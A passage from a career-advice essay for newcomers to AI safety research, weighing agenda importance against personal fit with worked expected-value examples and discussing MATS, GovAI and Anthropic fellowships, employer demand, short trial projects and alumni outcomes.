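A is slightly ahead, but if she would be 1.5 times as productive in B, her work there has an expected value of 2.1, and she should choose B. Now suppose she is 95 per cent confident in A. The expected values become 1.95 for A and 1.05 for B. Her extra productivity raises B only to 1.575, so she should choose A. She would be indifferent at 80 per cent confidence.

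Personal fit should therefore count for more when newcomers are less confident in their judgement of the agendas. Most are, or should be, much closer to 60 per cent confident than 95 per cent, given how much the experts disagree.

One agenda might be worth 10 or 100 times as much as another, not just twice as much. The next table shows how many times as productive she must be in B before B becomes the better choice.

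| How much more the better agenda is worth | 60% confident in A | 80% confident in A | 95% confident in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.14 | 1.50 | 1.86 |
| 10 times | 1.39 | 2.93 | 6.59 |
| 100 times | 1.49 | 3.86 | 15.97 |

At 60 per cent confidence, the figure never rises above 1.5, however large the gap, because there is still a 40 per cent chance that the gap favours B. At 95 per cent, a large gap outweighs any plausible difference in fit.

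This changes if one agenda has far more potential upside than the other. Suppose A might be worth 100 times as much as B, while B could be worth at most twice as much as A. If she is 60 per cent confident that A is better, the expected values are 60.4 for A and 1.4 for B, and she should choose A unless she would be about 43 times as productive in B. Some theorists think their own work has this kind of upside. A newcomer who accepts their estimate should largely ignore fit, but she should first check why she believes the estimate, since her choice depends almost entirely on it.

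The example also assumes that neither agenda does harm. If B had a 60 per cent chance of being worth −2 per unit and a 40 per cent chance of being worth 2, its expected value would be −0.4, and working 1.5 times as productively would lower it to −0.6. Harm is a real concern, because 80,000 Hours reports that researchers sometimes think a rival approach increases the risk of catastrophe.

Crowding matters too, because extra people usually add less to an agenda that already has many. But a crowded agenda may also have the most mentors, which improves a beginner's fit. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorts the projects and mentors at four fellowships by theme. Lists like this show newcomers where the mentors are and where many other newcomers are about to go.

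### What employers wanted in 2024

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS interviewed 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others about what kinds of people the field needed. It sorted researchers into three types. Connectors are conceptual thinkers who link theory to experiments and start new lines of work. Iterators are strong experimentalists who run many tests in succession and learn quickly from the results. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects.

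Most employers wanted iterators. Safety teams at the big AI companies had long backlogs of experiments and preferred experienced iterators with a strong machine learning background. Organisations with fewer than ten staff wanted iterators because most of them existed to pursue one connector's vision and did not need a second connector. They began to need amplifiers as they approached about 20 staff. Universities mainly wanted iterators but valued connectors more than other employers did. MATS had too little data on governance organisations to include them.

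A member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the team's most important vacancy was for a manager, and that research engineers mattered more than MATS had suggested. A more basic objection was that existing organisations can describe only their own needs. One commenter compared asking them how many connectors they want to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS accepted that it had deliberately said little about who should found new organisations. The interviews are therefore poor evidence about what the field was missing, though they give a decent idea of who could get a job in 2024. The interviewees also disagreed about future needs.

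When Yong applied for jobs in autumn 2025, the opportunities were mostly in multilingual AI and post-training (the later stages of training a model), because Yong had published little on core safety topics. Yong began applying again near the end of the fellowship, had attractive offers within about a month, and found that only one or two papers had really mattered. One successful search cannot show what employers want in general, but it suggests that a short period of relevant work can outweigh years in a neighbouring field.

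Demand for conceptual thinkers may also have grown. In October 2026, Anthropic posted a job notice, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, inviting philosophers, economists, lawyers and others to spend four months on questions that have no single checkable answer. But the fellows will mostly test and improve how well Claude reasons in their own fields, which is quite different from setting a safety agenda.

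### What AI assistance changes

MATS suggested in 2024 that two iterators could be compared by counting their papers or code contributions, or by seeing who finished a coding test faster. AI help can now inflate all of these measures. In 2025 Nanda told Wiblin that language models were good at junior-level work but quite bad at matching experts. By April 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* had built agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A beginner can get far more done with such tools, but so can everyone else, so skill at carrying out a well-defined experiment sets people apart less than it used to.

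In a June 2026 talk, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, warned young researchers that a single prompt to a new model might soon surpass a result that had taken them two years, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026). He advised them to pick directions that benefit from better models. He uses Claude every day for code, charts and checking for errors, but writes his own first drafts because he thinks people who hand over their writing also hand over their thinking.

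Anthropic wrote in its residency notice that, as models improve, setting an agenda and deciding which problems deserve the effort are becoming the most important skills in AI research. This seems to clash with Nanda's advice to beginners in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, which is to leave research taste for later and start with skills that give quick feedback, such as coding and running experiments.

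The two views mostly don't conflict, because Anthropic is describing which skill is becoming most valuable and Nanda is describing the order in which to learn skills. The residency is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, who already have years of practice at choosing problems, and even they will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers outline. Anthropic runs a separate fellowship for newcomers. Its main technical requirement is strong Python, and applicants need no PhD, publications or machine learning experience, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). Nanda also values taste. He told Wiblin that the field still needs people who can set new agendas, and that a PhD is often a better place to learn this than a company.

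Because AI agents can speed up experiments, it makes sense for a beginner to start practising research taste earlier than Nanda suggested in 2025, while still learning enough about experiments to notice when an agent has botched one. If each idea takes two weeks to code and test, she can try about ten in five months. If an agent cuts that to two days, she can try ten in three weeks and find out much sooner which of her hunches were good.

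Research judgement may not stay scarce. Anthropic is trying to measure how well models evaluate research proposals, partly because it may need to automate safety research. It considers this evaluation one of the hard-to-verify parts of research, which is a reason to expect models to improve at it more slowly than at coding, but not a strong enough reason to plan a whole career around.

### Why early impressions of fit mislead

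A student may love her first month of interpretability because the tutorial is excellent and she sees plots within minutes, while her first month of governance may be a badly run reading group. She would learn very little from this comparison about how well she would do in either job, because it mostly reflects the quality of the two courses. Ngo's advice to begin with work that gives fast feedback makes this worse, since the student never tries slower fields under fair conditions. She may end up streetlighting, or choosing problems because they are easy to study, while believing that she has found her fit.

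Fit should also get less weight when the newcomer is unsure of it. Suppose the newcomer in the example is equally likely to be 1.5 times or 0.75 times as productive in B as in A. On average she would be 1.125 times as productive, which gives B an expected value of 1.575. That is just below A's 1.6, so her weak hunch about importance is enough to tip the choice to A.

People also get better with practice. 80,000 Hours says that enjoyment can follow expertise, and advises people to practise for some time before switching. It has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in under a year, though others may need several. Ngo finds that physicists and mathematicians overestimate how much theory they need for deep learning, when first-year undergraduate mathematics and good coding are enough to start. He is less encouraging about alignment theory, which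 he thinks takes exceptional mathematical skill. Personal fit is best judged by how good someone would be after a year of practice, and a week of struggling with Python is weak evidence of that.

Even an accurate sense of fit may not narrow the choice to one agenda. Someone who enjoys running experiments and analyzing the results would probably suit both interpretability and evaluations, and would have to choose between them based on their importance and which mentor is available.

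## Trying an agenda through small projects and fellowships

In the comments on Nanda's 2025 guide, a recent graduate asked whether a full-time newcomer should spend hours, days or weeks choosing an agenda before learning its basics. Nanda didn't give a figure, but answered that starting to learn the basics is one of the best ways to explore. Many people who are completely new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project when they apply to work with him. He expects this to teach them much more about whether they want to do interpretability than reading papers would. He still recommended reading the key recent papers in each field, but warned that newcomers often spend all their time looking for the best possible thing to do and forget to do anything. The graduate recognised the habit, because each article they read had persuaded them of a different plan.

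Nanda made one exception, saying that trying things out is less helpful for someone whose priority is to think hard about theories of change. Small projects provide good evidence about whether an agenda suits someone, but poor evidence about its importance. A student who spends a weekend training probes can learn that she likes the work, but she won't learn whether a company would ever use a probe.

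### From a weekend to a month

Nanda's guide advises newcomers to spend at most a month of full-time work on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. These projects don't need to be original, but newcomers should spend at least an hour after each one working out what went wrong. They should then work in sprints of one to two weeks, switching to something else after each sprint unless the project looks truly promising. Within a project, they should try another approach after two hours of learning nothing, and they can pick another problem after two or three dead ends.

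He designed this for learning interpretability, not for comparing it with anything else. Someone who wants to compare agendas needs trials of a similar size in the other fields, which might look like this:

| Agenda | A small trial | Time | What to ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Train a probe to detect one idea in a small open model, then try to fool it | 2–5 days | Did she want to keep testing after the first good plot? |
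| Evaluations | Write 15 tasks for one ability, run two models on them, read every log, and have a friend attempt the tasks | 3–5 days | How many of the models' failures were really faults in the tasks, and did she enjoy finding them? |
| Alignment theory | Take one published definition and look for a case where it gives the wrong answer | 2 weeks | Can she say exactly why each attempt failed? |
| Governance | Write two pages on how an official could check that a company is obeying one particular rule | 1–2 weeks | Did a reader who knows the subject learn anything? |

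The last two take longer because the quality of the work can't be checked automatically. A governance trial needs a reader who has worked on policy, and it is best to find that person before starting.

A month-long trial can be worth the delay, as an example with invented numbers shows. A newcomer with three years (156 weeks) of work ahead of her could start on her current favourite agenda today. Or she could first spend 4 weeks trying another, with a 25 per cent chance of discovering that she is 1.3 times as productive there. Her average productivity over the remaining 152 weeks would then be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1.075, so she would produce 152 × 1.075 = 163.4 weeks' worth of work. That is 7.4 weeks more than if she skipped the trial, even if the trial itself produces nothing useful.

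The trial is worthwhile if the chance of such a discovery is above about 9 per cent and she has a few years to make up the lost time. With only one year, she would produce 48 × 1.075 = 51.6 weeks' worth of work, slightly less than the 52 she would get by starting at once.

The calculation also depends on her reading the trial correctly. Suppose there is a further 10 per cent chance that a lucky result leads her into an agenda where she is only 0.7 times as productive. The gain then falls from 7.4 weeks to 2.8. If the trial is as likely to mislead her as to help her, she loses the 4 weeks on average.

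### What a fellowship involves

A fellowship is a much bigger trial. MATS, for example, has seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Policy and Governance, Strategy and Forecasting, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. Interpretability and evaluations fall under Empirical. Each track is divided into streams, and MATS says applying to a stream is like applying to a PhD supervisor.

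For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS first asked applicants to choose their tracks, answer some questions, name two references and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who advanced in the Empirical track took one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, including a coding test of three to five hours, before they could apply to streams. Applicants who advanced in the other tracks could apply to streams directly. Mentors then ranked the applicants they wanted, often after an interview or a work test, and MATS made offers based on both mentors' and applicants' rankings.

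MATS says it accepts about 4 to 7 per cent of applicants. The programme is growing, though, from 98 fellows and 57 mentors on its *Summer 2025* page to an announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December. MATS offers a $19,200 stipend with free housing and food, so people without savings can afford to try it.

The research phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks, normally at 40 hours a week in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also see a research manager, who helps when they get stuck. They traditionally present their results at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted roughly 80 per cent of applicants. In 2025, MATS reported that 75 of 98 fellows were continuing, so for most of that cohort it became much longer than a three-month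 experiment.

A 12-week fellowship is too long if its only purpose is to test fit. With the numbers from the earlier example, the newcomer would end up with 144 × 1.075 = 154.8 weeks' worth of work, a little less than if she had never tried anything. Finding out about fit is a secondary benefit, and the main reasons to go are that fellows often write a paper, learn a great deal and meet people who might hire them.

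Applying also takes a lot of time. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reports 31 hours spent on an application in 2024, including nine interviews in one week, and says most people probably spent less. Another applicant, to a more recent round, counted 22 hours, 13 of them on questions for individual streams, and didn't get an offer. They also spent about 40 hours applying to six other programmes and won places at three. Since most applicants will be turned down, it makes sense to favour applications that are worth doing even if they fail. A short research task can teach an applicant quite a lot about an agenda, unlike a general coding test.

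Neel Nanda's MATS stream is the best example of trying an agenda this way. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. The top 32 or so would enter a paid five-week online exploration phase, ending in a two-week research sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would go on to the 12-week research phase. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave similar numbers for the following summer, with almost three months between the two phases. About three-quarters of those in the exploration phase go no further, but they have had five weeks to find out whether they like the work, and they still have time to make other plans.

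### One mentor's agenda at a time

An applicant can apply to as many streams as she likes, but she usually ends up in one, where she tests one mentor's agenda. How much say she has over her project varies. In a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow chooses the tactics. In a stream on the foundations of agency, mentor and fellow aim to settle on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, most fellows work on several projects, all chosen to serve the centre's own research goals. A fellow who dislikes a summer of theory work may dislike theory in general, or only that kind of theory or that mentor.

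The Anthropic stream comes closer to letting fellows compare agendas. Its mentors pitch projects on topics that include the internals of models, human oversight of AI systems, and security. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, which is enough time for one or two projects of the size Nanda recommends to beginners. However, the stream covers only experimental work on language models, so fellows can't use it to find out whether they are suited to governance work.

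A newcomer interested in governance might apply to GovAI, a research organisation that runs fellowships in Britain and Washington. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), the fellowships last three months and are open to people early in their careers and to established professionals who are new to the field. Each fellow does one research project under a supervisor. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes it as a project "of their choice", and some fellows explore entirely new topics while others extend earlier work.

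A GovAI fellow who chooses her own question finds out whether she can pick a good one, whereas a MATS fellow on an assigned project mostly finds out whether she can carry out a project. The GovAI fellow also runs a greater risk of spending three months on a bad question. People who already have a question they care about will probably get more from choosing their own, but most beginners don't have one yet.

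### What happened to the fellows

MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants a job in the field. But MATS picks people who are already motivated and capable, many of whom would have entered AI safety anyway. When it asked fellows in the winter of 2023–24 what they would have done without the programme, 24 per cent chose independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 per cent chose it with one.

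In an older survey, from 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of the respondents, 49 per cent were employed or interning in alignment or a closely related area, and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78 per cent. People who have left a field may be less inclined to answer its surveys. The true figure could be anywhere from about 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were still doing such work, to about 90 per cent, if all of them were.

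Neither figure has a control group. MATS could get fairly close to one by following up with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since its mentors already rank them. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which analyses a dataset of more than 600 fellows, leaves it to future work to measure how many remain in the field after one, two or three years. The paper describes the counterfactual question as the hardest of all and acknowledges that it has no method for answering it yet.

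Even a perfect study of this kind would not show whether fellows had chosen the right agenda. The comments in the 2024 survey are more useful for judging that than the percentages. One person said that MATS had probably steered them into technical research, and put less than 70 per cent on this being good. Another found the experience slightly negative and came away feeling out of place in the AI safety community, but wondered whether this was useful to realise. Someone who discovers after three months that a field doesn't suit them has had a successful trial, even though they lower the alumni figure.

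### How the supply of places steers people

Newcomers can try only the agendas that somebody offers. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 per cent of the presentations by MATS fellows featured interpretability, and MATS decided in 2024 to make interpretability less dominant. It chooses mentors with the help of outside advisers, who rate them, and the mentors then choose fellows. For the winter of 2024–25, MATS reported these figures:

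| Track | Mentors who applied | Mentors accepted | Share of fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 23% |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 22% |
| AI agency (mostly theory) | 15 | 6 | 13% |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 10% |

MATS accepted 29 per cent of the interpretability mentors who applied and 57 per cent of the evaluations mentors. The advisers were hardly hostile to interpretability, since half of them worked on it. MATS accepted every mentor they rated 7 out of 10 or higher, and chose some lower-rated mentors to add variety. This seems sensible, but a student who applied that winter was more likely to end up in evaluations, and less likely to end up in interpretability, than if MATS had accepted the same share of mentors from each field. She might easily have mistaken her placement for evidence of which agenda suited her.

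Experimental work still dominates. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 37 streams under Empirical for winter 2027, 12 under Policy and Governance, and 6 under Theory. Four of the 6 theory streams also appear under Empirical, so only 2 are purely theoretical. Streams vary in size, so these numbers don't show how many places each area has, but someone who wants to try pure theory has very few chances to do so at MATS.

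Garg's December 2026 list covers MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. Garg, who had been applying for such places for months with little success, wanted to find out where the field is betting on training its next researchers, and describes fellowship projects as "more like a bet than a menu". This is a helpful way to read these lists, because a long list of projects in one area shows that mentors and funders believe in it, and they may all have got that belief from the same few people.

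*AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost every entry programme is for researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in the field. MATS added its Founding and Field-Building track only in autumn 2026. A newcomer could therefore complete several research fellowships without discovering that they would make an excellent manager.

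### Do short trials reward easy problems?

The alignment theorist John Wentworth argued in December 2024 that most of the field was streetlighting, or avoiding the hard problems. If he is right, a habit of short trials could make this worse, because a rule of changing direction after two weeks favours problems that yield results within two weeks.

Suppose two equally talented newcomers each spend a month on a small project. One tries to define what it means for a system to keep the same goal while it learns, and ends up with three definitions that don't work. The other measures how a model responds to a new kind of prompt, and ends up with a good graph and a popular blog post. By Nanda's default, the first should pivot and the second should probably continue. The second also has something to show a fellowship, and may be choosing fellows a few years later. If the first does pivot, the field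 has one fewer person working on the harder problem, even though neither newcomer made a mistake.

Experimentalists reply that theorists can't tell whether they are making progress without experiments. The newcomer with three failed definitions might be a month closer to the right one or at the start of ten wasted years, and would feel much the same either way. Partly for this reason, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* commits Nanda's team to measuring progress empirically. Theorists get some feedback from counterexamples, but a definition with no known counterexamples can still be useless for building a safe system.

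The reply is a good reason to want experiments in the field as a whole, but it doesn't justify using the two-week rule to choose between agendas. Nanda proposed the rule for people learning to do research, and it works well for them because they benefit from finishing many projects quickly. Someone comparing theory with evaluations needs a different test for each. After two weeks of theory, she can fairly ask whether her failures taught her anything, for instance whether her third definition avoids the flaw that ruled out the first. An experienced theorist can judge this from a few pages of notes, and she should ask one to do so before giving up.

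### What to write down before a trial

It is easy to explain away a disappointing trial afterwards, or to read too much into a pleasant one. A page of notes made beforehand helps with both. Suppose a student plans to spend a week on evaluations and then two weeks on theory. She could write down:

- **How important she thinks each agenda is, and why.** She puts them about level, mostly because two people she trusts disagree.
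- **What she expects to happen.** She expects to finish the evaluation tasks in four days and to find at least one counterexample in theory.
- **What would count as good fit.** In evaluations, she would want to fix the faulty tasks without being told to. In theory, she would be able to explain each failure to a friend.
- **When she will stop.** She will give each trial its full time, even if the first few days go badly.
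- **What else could explain the result.** The evaluations tutorial is much better than anything she has found for theory, and an AI agent will write most of her code.
- **Who will read the work.** A former fellow has agreed to look at the evaluation, and a doctoral student at the theory notes.

When the three weeks are over, she can compare the page with what happened. If she finished the evaluation in two days because the agent did nearly everything, she has learned little about her own ability and should repeat part of it by hand. If theory went worse than she expected but the doctoral student thinks her third attempt was a real improvement on the first, another two weeks would be reasonable. She should change her estimate of an agenda's importance only if she can name something she learned about its theory of change, for example that small changes in wording reversed her test results.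 Enjoying the work is a reason to revise her estimate of fit.
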